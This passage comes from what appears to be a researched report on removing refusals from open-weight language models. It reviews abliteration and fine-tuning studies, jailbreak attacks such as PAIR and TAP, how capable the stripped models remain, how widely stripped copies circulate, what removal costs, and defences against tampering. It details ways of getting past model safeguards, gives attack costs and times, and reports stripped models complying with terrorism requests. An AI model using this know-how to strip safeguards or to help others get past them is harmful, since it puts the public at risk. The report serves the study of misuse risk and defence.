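Young tested a claim by the developer of a newer editing method, who had reported that removing a direction usually works on older models but often fails on the latest ones. If so, recent safety training would provide some protection against the best-known form of abliteration. But the claim also helped the developer argue for the newer method, and nobody before Young had tested it independently.

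Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and the fifth was a smaller Qwen pair. He edited every model with at least three methods based on directions. One removed the mean-difference direction, one did so while preserving the overall size of the weights, and one removed several directions. He also used the newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts parts of the model until their outputs on harmful requests resemble their outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a direction. An automatic search tuned each edit, with the same budget for every method and the same limit on how much an edit could disturb the model's answers to harmless prompts.

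He then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts that the search hadn't used, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Removal counted as harder if the newer model refused more of the prompts than the older one did after the same kind of edit. The table's middle three columns give the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Older → newer model | Before editing | After direction methods (average) | After the optimisation method | Lowest refusal rate under any method |
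|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

The change ranged from −1 to +37 points with the direction methods and from −26 to +34 with the optimisation method. None of the four larger pairs met Young's prediction that the newer model would keep more of its refusals under every method.

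The OLMo pair comes closest to supporting the developer's claim. The two original models refused about equally often, but the direction methods were much less effective on the newer one. The direction method that preserves the size of the weights left a refusal rate of 3.6% in the older model and 65.0% in the newer. The optimisation method left a rate of only 10.8% in the newer model, slightly lower than the rate it left in the older one.

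Gemma-4-31B shows how much the choice of method can matter. The unedited model refused 89.3% of the prompts. The simplest method, removing the mean-difference direction, failed completely and left the refusal rate at 90.1%. The optimisation method reduced it to 0.6%, the lowest rate for any of Young's main edits. Testing only the simplest method would therefore have made the model look very robust.

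The ranking was reversed for Qwen3.8-27B, whose refusal rate was 40.4% after the optimisation method and 14.0% after the best direction method. Based on the developer's account, one would expect the opposite.

The last column of the table is probably the most useful for estimating misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to commit to a method in advance. The column compares the best result on each older model with the best result on the newer one. By this measure, removing refusals became somewhat harder in three pairs, stayed about the same for Mistral Small and became much easier for Gemma. After editing, the newer models refused between 0.6% and 18.0% of the prompts, down from between 73.6% and 89.9%. Picking the best of several edits favours edits that did well by chance, but an attacker can also test several and keep the best.

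### How much refusal was really left

Even these figures probably overstate how well the newer models resist this kind of editing. Young also tested eight stripped copies published by others, and four of them refused less than his own best edit of the same model. A public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his edit, and a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These copies had moved further from the original models' behaviour than his edits had, but their average scores on ability tests stayed within one point of the originals. Much of the refusal that survived in his study therefore seems to reflect his fixed search budget and his limit on side effects, both of which an attacker can relax.

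The searches were also inexpensive. For the larger models, a typical search took 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU with a direction method and 81 minutes with the optimisation method. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, these searches would cost $1.50 and $6.75. An attacker who tried all four methods twice would spend less than $25 on computing.

The comparisons between generations are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Young ran each edit of the larger models only once, although the automatic search involves chance. When he repeated all ten edits on the small pair with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the optimisation method, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but the difference disappeared in the second.

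Young used the small pair to estimate how much the other results might vary by chance, and tried two reasonable assumptions about that variation. Among the average changes in refusal, only the OLMo increase from the direction methods was clearly larger than chance variation under both assumptions. The large changes for Qwen and Gemma from the optimisation method were clear under only one. A second run of the larger models could shift several entries in the table considerably.

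The results also depended on the test prompts. Young wrote or collected 200 of the 972 himself, all requests for malicious code, and took the rest from public test sets. After the direction methods were applied, Gemma-4-31B refused 49.3 percentage points more of the code requests than its predecessor did, but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones. Its refusals may therefore be harder to remove than its predecessor's for malicious code, but easier to remove for other requests.

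Nobody checked the judge's decisions on the edited models by hand, although a second automatic judge broadly agreed with them and still found a large increase for OLMo (32.3 points instead of 36.9). A separate classifier labeled only 75.1% of the larger edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Young also collected only one answer to each prompt, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model that can reason before it answers might refuse more often.

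Where a newer model did resist the edit, the reason may have had little to do with safety. The Gemma and OLMo models have an extra rescaling step after some of the edited weights, which restores part of the refusal direction. Young corrected one of the direction methods for this. Refusal in Gemma-4-31B fell by another 19.9 points, but the model's average score on ability tests also fell by 21.4 points, so the correction would be of little use to an attacker. The rescaling step explained little of the difference between the two OLMo models, as the newer one still kept 57.0 points more refusal than the older one after the correction. The newer models also differ from their predecessors in size, design and training data, and Young didn't test which of these differences mattered.

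Some of the newer Qwen and Mistral models' apparent resistance comes from the fact that they refused more of the prompts before any editing. After subtracting that difference, the increase in resistance to the direction methods almost vanishes for Qwen, and the newer Mistral Small's refusals look easier to remove than the older model's. Developers seem to have taught these models to refuse more requests without making the refusals harder to remove.

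The results show that one removal method can lose much of its effect from one release to the next, as happened with OLMo, while another still works. They don't show that removal is getting steadily harder. Developers can also train models to resist abliteration, but Young didn't establish whether anyone had done so for the models he tested. He tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models comes from separate work, such as Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and doesn't compare generations.

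A misuse estimate therefore shouldn't treat a model's safeguards as stronger just because the model is recent or one attempt to remove them failed. Young suggests that anyone who claims a model resists removal of its refusals should meet a minimum standard: try at least one direction method and one optimisation method, run each at least twice, allow for different amounts of damage to the model, and have people check a sample of the judges' decisions. His own study met the requirement for repeated runs only on the small pair.

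## What a stripped model can still do

Premise 3 is that a stripped model keeps its capability. A refusal rate can't test this because it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are useful when it complies.

### Compliance and competence

An attacker needs a model's compliance, but also its competence, meaning its ability to carry the request out:

P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, given that it complies)

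Removing refusals makes a model comply with more harmful requests, but it may also make the model's answers less accurate. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% while the accuracy of the answers falls from 80% to 40%, the share of harmful requests that get an accurate answer rises from 4% to 38%. Counting refusals would show only the rise in compliance, which would be the same even if accuracy had fallen to zero.

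Reading a model's answers doesn't always show whether they are correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that refused a school maths problem because the researchers had reworded it to be about drug trafficking. After a jailbreak, the model gave detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge who looks for specific and convincing answers might well give this one a high score, and an attacker who doesn't already know the correct answer would also have trouble spotting the error.

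Searching for refusal phrases exaggerated the success of some jailbreaks, but it can also understate compliance. In Young's comparison of four abliteration tools, a search for stock refusal phrases classed 72.2% of 900 answers as compliant, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% as compliant. Most of the difference came from answers that included a disclaimer and then did what the user had asked. In his later study of newer models, phrase counts agreed with a language-model judge on average but differed from it by a mean of 7 percentage points for individual models.

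### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured compliance and competence separately, before and after removing safeguards. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Ideally, they would have used realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous in itself, so they used two substitutes. For competence, they took the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The researchers recorded which of the four options the model considered most probable, so even a model that was inclined to refuse gave an answer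 they could mark. For compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of a language model and used the StrongREJECT grader to decide whether each reply complied. They then calculated:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before

The table applies these formulas to their published biology figures. Fine-tuning here means training on 51 harmful examples, and the gap is calculated from whichever method left the model more capable.

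| Model | Accuracy of original | Capability of original | After fine-tuning | After abliteration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 | Not achieved | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | Failed | −0.15 |
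| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards hardly affected the models' knowledge. Abliteration and fine-tuning on the harmful examples each changed accuracy in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by at most 2 percentage points, except that the smallest Qwen model lost 6 points in biology and 5 in chemistry after fine-tuning. That model also complied less often after fine-tuning than before, which is why its gap is negative.

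The safety gap generally widens as models get larger, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but the increase isn't steady. Among the Llama models, the gap is largest at 8B. The original 70B model already complied with 18% of the biology requests, leaving less room for an increase, and fine-tuning was the only method the researchers could use to strip the 405B model. In the Qwen family, the gap grows from 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.65 at 72B, but more than half of that growth comes from the larger original model refusing more. The capability of the stripped models rises more consistently with size. For example, it goes from 0.33 to 0.68 in the fine-tuned Llama models without a drop at any step.

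The pattern is similar in the other two fields, although the scores are lower. In cybersecurity, accuracy rises from 36% for the 1B Llama model to 62% for the 405B model. Random guessing would score 25%, so the smallest model's score is evidence of very little knowledge. Yet if that model complied with every request, the formula would give it a capability of 0.36.

The multiplication also makes the strong assumptions that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and that a model able to recognise a correct option can also write correct instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues call the result only a proxy and say it may overestimate capability if models are worse at the dangerous questions.

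Fine-tuning on the harmful examples caused one clear loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores, which was in the quality of the Llama models' answers. When another language model rated each model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned Llama models' ratings were 5 to 23 points lower than before, with the smallest drop in the 405B model. Abliteration lowered the rating by 5 points in one small Qwen model and by no more than 2 in any other model. An attacker who fine-tunes a model may therefore get one that retains its knowledge but explains it less well.

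### Which methods reduce capability

The largest reported losses come from jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues wanted questions with known answers, so they took ordinary maths and biology questions and made models refuse them, either with an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning. They tried eight attacks on these artificial refusals and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ original accuracy

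The accuracy after the attack covers only the questions that the model answered, so the tax doesn't count any refusals that remain.

The tax, which is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under an attack, reached 92%. The worst attack was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. On school maths, PAIR cut a 70B Llama model's accuracy from about 94% to about 8%, a tax of 91%. A related attack, TAP, also had a high tax, even though its rewriting model was told to leave the core of the question alone. Larger models did no better, and an attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax.

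The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, on maths problems reworded to trigger its safety training. The jailbreak methods PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers measured this drop against the model's accuracy on problems about unicorns and magic potions, to check that odd wording wasn't the cause.

Fine-tuning, the only one of the eight attacks that changed the weights, largely preserved accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, did too. Nikolić and colleagues did not test abliteration. Their figure of 92% is therefore a reason to doubt some jailbreaks, but it isn't evidence that tampering damages a model. However, the fine-tuning result may be somewhat better than a real attacker would get, because the researchers trained on correct answers to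 questions on the same subject, which someone looking for dangerous knowledge usually wouldn't have, and they only had to undo refusals they had just added.

Jailbreaks don't always have a high tax either, since Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability under theirs.

Tampering can seriously damage a model, and the clearest case is in Young's comparison of abliteration tools. One tool, which searches automatically for good settings, reduced Yi-1.5-9B's school maths score from 70.9% to 52.1%. Two simpler tools left it at 72.4% and 70.5%. The margin of error on each score is about 2.5 points, so the drop to 52.1% is much too large to be chance. But the tool that caused it barely changed Mistral 7B's score.

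Young suggests that maths and refusal may partly depend on the same components. The two simpler tools preserved maths, which seems to be evidence that an edit can remove refusals without harming it. But he reported refusal rates only for the automatic tool, so the simpler ones may have preserved maths partly by removing fewer refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues provide better evidence that thoroughly removing safeguards can do little harm to a model's abilities. Their abliterated Llama 3.1 8B complied with at least 98% of dangerous requests in all three fields, and its trivia rating fell by only one point. They didn't test maths, though, the ability that declined most in Young's comparison.

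### Damage or missing skill

If a stripped model complies with a request but fails at the task, it may have lost the necessary skill when its refusals were removed, or it may never have had that skill. An attacker can avoid the loss by removing refusals more carefully, but this won't give the model a skill it never had.

In *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), removing safeguards seems at first sight to make models more compliant but not more competent. The paper tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for help with misuse. Removing a single refusal direction from the activations as the models ran raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

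However, the models refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit and still refused 11% after it. If refusals scored zero, the original models averaged 0.46 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.55, on the tasks they attempted. With the same skill, attempting 89% of the tasks would give 0.55 × 0.89, or about 0.49, which is almost what Isaac and Gervais found. The small gain is therefore consistent with an edit that left the models' skill unchanged, and most of the remaining failures were probably tasks these small models couldn't do anyway.

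In their pilot, which used fewer prompts, the same kind of edit did lower the three models' security scores, by 0.08 to 0.12. Removing a random direction sometimes had a similar effect, which suggests that the drop came from disturbing the activations in general, not from the specific direction removed. With so few prompts, the drop could also be partly chance.

Isaac and Gervais then fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of security work. The average security score rose to 0.87, while unsafe compliance was only 0.13. Some of this improvement may come from the models learning the form of answer that the scoring rules rewarded. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the pass rate rose only from 25% to 50%. Even so, someone who can fine-tune a model can also train it on a skill it lacks, so the original model's ability isn't an upper limit.

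*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations more clearly. The researchers wanted flawed code to train vulnerability detectors, so they asked three Qwen2.5-Coder models to rewrite 70 pieces of safe code so that each contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert database commands through an ordinary input field. Twenty pieces came from longer web applications and 50 were short snippets. Three automatic detectors examined the results, and two of the researchers checked everything that a detector flagged. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the longer applications first and the snippets second.

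| Model | Refused before abliteration | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7B | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14B | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After abliteration, refusals fell to zero or nearly zero in all three models. The 14B model had looked incapable of the task because it never attempted it, but it now succeeded almost every time. The 7B model had succeeded on about 81% of the longer applications it attempted. After abliteration it succeeded on 90% of all of them, so it seems to have already been able to do the tasks it refused.

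The 3B model complied and often failed, both before and after abliteration. Sometimes it copied the safe code and only added a comment, and sometimes it changed the wrong part. Its scores before and after differed no more than scores from repeated runs do. Abliteration had little refusal to remove, and it couldn't add the skill the model lacked.

This is fairly strong evidence about one simple task in one family of models. Each request specified the flaw and how to introduce it, so the task was much easier than finding an unknown flaw in someone else's software and exploiting it. A 14B model that succeeds at this task could still be useless for a real attack.

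Carleo and colleagues' comparison also suggests how to interpret failures elsewhere. If a stripped model fails at a task the original could do when it didn't refuse, removing the safeguards probably damaged it. If the original attempted the same kind of task and also failed, the model probably never had the skill. When the original refuses everything, as the 14B model did, researchers need a similar task that it will attempt.

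### Losses an attacker can avoid

An attacker can avoid most of the damage from removing safeguards by trying several methods and comparing the results. A standard maths test would have revealed the problem with Yi-1.5-9B, and another tool might have avoided it. Public tests of general ability are free and take a few hours of computing to run on a small model.

The attacker has to run such tests, however. Abliteration tools often use a quicker check, which measures how much the edit changes the model's prediction of the first token in its replies to harmless prompts. Young found that a small change on this measure did not guarantee a small loss of capability, so an attacker who relies on it alone could damage the model without noticing.

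An attacker also can't learn from general tests whether a particular dangerous answer is correct. Errors probably protect more against beginners, who may act on a mistake that an expert might spot. But this protection comes from the limits of the model and its user, and the safeguards add to it only if removing them makes errors more common.

A model's lack of skill is harder to overcome, although an attacker can train the model further or switch to a larger one. Larger models generally know more, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced answer quality least in the largest Llama model. There is less evidence on long, practical tasks. The most relevant result is probably still the small loss that Fasano and colleagues measured on some cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.3.

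Premise 3 therefore holds well enough for a misuse estimate to start from the capability of the stripped model. Starting from the released model can be very misleading. In the biology results, the original 1B and 405B Llama models had almost the same effective dangerous capability, at 0.01 and 0.03, but scored 0.33 and 0.68 after fine-tuning. The safety gap isn't a good starting point either. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 because the original already complied with 75% of the biology requests.

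The estimate should use the most capable version that a careful attacker could produce, since a botched removal is weak evidence of what a better one would leave. TamperBench applies this by limiting how much capability a model may lose in an attack, and OpenAI followed a similar principle when it tested gpt-oss after adversarial training. If a stripped model fails, an evaluator should check whether another removal method does better before treating the failure as a limit of the model. If the original model also lacks the skill, as Carleo and colleagues' 3B model seems to, the estimate can be low.

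## Ready-made stripped models

Most people who want a stripped model can download one for free, because someone else has usually removed the refusals already and posted the result, often on the same site as the original. Premise 4 of the argument, that one removal serves everyone, depends on this. If the premise is true, the effort and expense of removal matter mainly to the few people who publish stripped models, since everyone else only has to find a copy and run it.

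### Sharing the cost

Spread over everyone who downloads a stripped model, the cost has two parts:

average cost per download = (cost of removal ÷ number of downloads) + cost of finding and running a copy

The first part can become very small as more people download the model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, includes figures from the creator of a popular abliteration tool. He claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads each. If every removal cost $200, the whole budget that Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023, the cost would be about five cents per download. At $25, which is more than Young's searches would have cost for one model, it would be less than a cent. The people downloading don't pay even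 that, because the publisher has already paid for the removal.

Suppose a new safeguard raised the cost of stripping a model from $200 to $20,000. Few individuals would pay that for their own use. But if one person paid it and published the result, the cost would still be only about $5.40 per download, and everyone else could get the stripped model as easily as before. A safeguard therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to publish a stripped model, which is much harder than stopping a typical user.

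### Three counts

There are three estimates of how many stripped models are available. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". (A repository is a page that holds the files for one model, or sometimes several.) In May 2026, NPR reported the number of abliterated models on the same site, in a story that WXXI News published as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The third estimate is a count by the tool's author.

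| Source | Date | What it covers | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| NPR, via WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Not given |
| Tool author, via The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with his tool | Over 3,500 | 13 million |

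The same model could appear in all three counts, so they can't be added together. Sokhansanj's 8,608 includes models stripped by any method, while NPR's figure of about 6,000 covers only abliterated ones, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

The tenfold rise that NPR reported is probably real growth, but it started from a low base. Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction only in 2024, and new tools have since automated the editing. Abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by other methods on Hugging Face, according to research NPR cites from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

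NCITE also demonstrated stripped models to members of Congress on 22 April 2026, according to its host, the University of Nebraska at Omaha (2026). One congressman said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". But according to the copy of NPR's story published by WYSU (2026), people can download these models and the tools for making them from ordinary, well-known sites, so finding one is not much of a barrier.

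Stripped models are still a small part of what people share. Hugging Face had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj did his search, so the 8,608 repositories he found were about 0.4% of the total. Their combined downloads were only slightly higher than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Stripped versions of new models appear soon after release. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models tended to jump after major open-weight releases, and the tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He was describing his own product, but his claim is plausible for a model of moderate size, given how quickly Young's searches ran. Anyone estimating misuse shouldn't assume that only the original version of a new model will be available for long.

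### What the numbers leave out

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count could come from a much smaller number of original safeguard removals, because people often convert a stripped model into other file formats or compress it to run on cheaper machines, then post each version separately. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. One account had 1,593 repositories, 18.5% of the total, and seems to belong to an individual who systematically converts and hosts models.

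Sokhansanj's keywords also picked up some models that may never have been stripped. The keyword "roleplay", for example, would match a model built for interactive fiction even if no one had removed its refusals. But the search would have missed stripped models with unremarkable names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, treats finding these models as the main difficulty in studying them, and traces the links between models to find more.

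Downloads are an equally poor guide to the number of users. Someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may download the same model each day, and Hugging Face counts every download but doesn't publish how many different people made them. The total also excludes 837 repositories for which Sokhansanj couldn't get figures, and any copies people shared privately. Even an exact count wouldn't measure how much a model is used, because someone can download it once and use it for years.

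Downloads also vary widely around the average of 3,700. In Sokhansanj's data, models uploaded by five accounts made up 60.6% of downloads, and those uploaded by 20 accounts made up 85.8%. If the tool author's models follow a similar pattern, a few have been downloaded very often and most hardly at all. If a removal costs $200 and only 50 people download the model, the cost is $4 per download. This doesn't weaken the argument about shared costs much, because someone looking for a stripped model will probably choose a popular one.

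### Whether the copies work

A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the originals with 19.2%. An AI judge classified the answers, and its decisions on whether a model had complied matched his own for 99.7% of a sample of 300.

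Other writers may quote 74.1% and 18.8%, which come from an earlier preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. That preprint used a different judge, which matched Sokhansanj's own ratings only 89.0% of the time when he later checked it on the same sample. The later figures are more reliable, although he was the only person who rated the sample.

The 80% average is an imperfect measure of how these models respond to dangerous requests. Some of the prompts were unsafe only under a particular country's rules, such as one asking for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Others asked for biased statements about women or minorities, and the modified models refused these more often than other requests. For prompts in the harmful instructions category, compliance rose from almost nothing in the original models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

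The gap between originals and copies also depends on which originals he tested. One of the five, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, complied with 39% of the prompts before anyone modified it. None of the other four complied with more than 18%.

The average across the 20 models matters less to an attacker than the most compliant one, which complied with nearly every prompt. Sokhansanj found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its compliance, and some 14B models were as compliant as 70B ones. Errors and nonsensical answers made up only about 3% of the modified models' responses, but the rest were not necessarily correct.

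Two other tests produced higher compliance rates. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation Hadley directs, sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were stripped copies that anyone could download from mainstream sites, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that Alice, the AI security company Orr co-founded, used the abliteration tool on six models and gave them 110 dangerous prompts. The models complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts.

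Alice sells AI safety services, so it benefits from alarming results. But its figures are close to what Dombrowski and colleagues found with their abliterated 8B model. When the Financial Times asked Google about similar tests on one of Google's models, the company didn't dispute the problem and called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models.

The label can still be badly wrong. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public variants of a 1B Llama model with the original. One that its publisher described as abliterated scored only 1.9 points lower on safety, so the edit seems to have removed few refusals. Another, fine-tuned for the stated purpose of operating other software, scored 5.7 points lower. Counts based on names will therefore include some models that still refuse and miss some that don't.

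A user who downloads a poor copy can try another, which takes time but little skill. Some of the public copies that Young tested refused less often than the ones he edited himself. Anyone making an estimate should assume that a determined user will end up with one of the better copies.

### Running a copy or renting one

It is easy to find a machine that can run a small stripped model. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, and the files typically took up 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Compressed versions of such models can run on some smartphones. A stripped copy can also be easier to download anonymously than the model it came from, because third parties who repost a model don't necessarily require the login that the original developer does.

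With the largest models, however, such as Kimi K3, posting a stripped copy doesn't help someone who has nowhere to run it. People who download the copy avoid the cost of stripping the model, but they still have to pay for the hardware.

A company can remove that second cost by running a stripped model on its own servers and selling access. This was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. In July 2026, Hadley warned that hardware was only a logistical barrier, which would disappear as soon as someone with enough machines offered a stripped frontier model as a service.

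By September, a company was selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3, the Z.AI model that Fasano and colleagues had tested. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports that Z.AI had released the original only a month earlier. Customers could use the stripped version through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch report. The company presents the service as a way for security teams to reproduce what attackers might do. It offers filters that customers can add and says it is working on preventing violent uses, but it hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks.

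Using a strong stripped model now requires little more than an account. This weakens Tse and colleagues' expectation that the risk from the largest models would come mainly from well-resourced actors.

However, hosting restores some protections that are lost when weights become public, such as monitoring and account bans. Whether the company uses them depends on its policies and the law, but a cautious criminal may prefer to run a weaker model on a private machine. An estimate should treat hosted and downloaded copies separately, because hosted copies are usually more capable but easier to monitor.

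### What people use them for

Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers, such as Carleo and colleagues in their work on vulnerability detectors, need realistic attacks to test their defences, and refusals get in the way. The people NPR interviewed for the story on WXXI News also mentioned catching criminals and helping police simulate possible terrorist attacks. Novelists may want violent scenes that an ordinary model won't write, and some users object to a company deciding what they may ask. The tool's author told NPR that he didn't want to work in the "stifling intellectual climate" created when a few companies decide what is acceptable.

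The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another recommended the abliteration tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes criminal services built on uncensored models. Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, but that figure covers all AI tools, not only stripped models.

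Nobody knows what proportion of users are harmful, because use on private machines isn't monitored and download figures don't measure intent. Suppose the 13 million downloads came from 2 million people. If one in 100 had a harmful purpose, that would be 20,000 people, and if one in 10,000 did, 200. Both proportions are guesses, and an estimate of harm based on them would vary by a factor of 100.

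Stripped models may do some harm even when their technical advice is wrong. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries less about the information than about models encouraging people. He had seen abliterated models respond to bomb plans with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. The capability tests discussed earlier wouldn't detect this effect.

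### Rules and takedowns

Hosting sites could try to remove stripped models, but their rules don't clearly cover such models. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to NPR's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A publisher can usually describe a stripped model as general-purpose, and the thousands still on the site in May 2026 suggest the company hasn't tried to ban them as a group. GitHub, the software-sharing site, told the Financial Times that it forbids material that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code also has educational and defensive value.

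In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts hosted 4,647 repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads. A hosting site could take those repositories down in a day, but users would switch to the 3,961 under other accounts. Some of the large accounts also host ordinary models, so closing them would affect many people who have no interest in stripped ones.

As with original models, saved copies would survive a takedown, and anyone could upload one again under a less obvious name. The abliteration tool's developer told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if platforms start removing these models.

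Even if every stripped model were taken down, users could still download the original and remove the refusals themselves with the abliteration tool, which automates most of the process. The Irish Times reports that Financial Times journalists used it to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Takedowns would therefore deter people who want a ready-made model, but they wouldn't add much difficulty for anyone prepared to follow instructions.

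Restricting access could achieve more with the largest models, because few people can strip or run one themselves. Hosted services are also easier to regulate than downloads, since they have owners, servers and paying customers. Hadley argues that companies running models for others should check customers who use stripped models at scale. This would not affect the small models already on people's laptops, but it could make anonymous access to the most capable stripped models harder to buy.

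## Defences meant to keep refusals in place

Takedowns and customer checks apply only after a model has been released. A developer could also prepare the weights before release so that people who download them can't easily remove the refusals. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to do this. Premise 5 of the argument is that none works well enough to matter.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or can do so only with much more difficulty. Only the second is realistic because, as Casper and colleagues point out, an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough further training. Qi and colleagues compare this kind of durability to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.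 A claim about a safeguard's durability needs similar terms, such as which attacks it covers and how much training the attacker can do.

A defence also has to leave a model worth using. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would stop anyone from recovering harmful answers, but it would also destroy the model's other abilities.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence that at least three other teams have since tested. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. The developer then checks how the attacked copy behaves and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 of these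 adjustments when protecting against dangerous knowledge and 100 when protecting refusals.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the model does what the trainer wants. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

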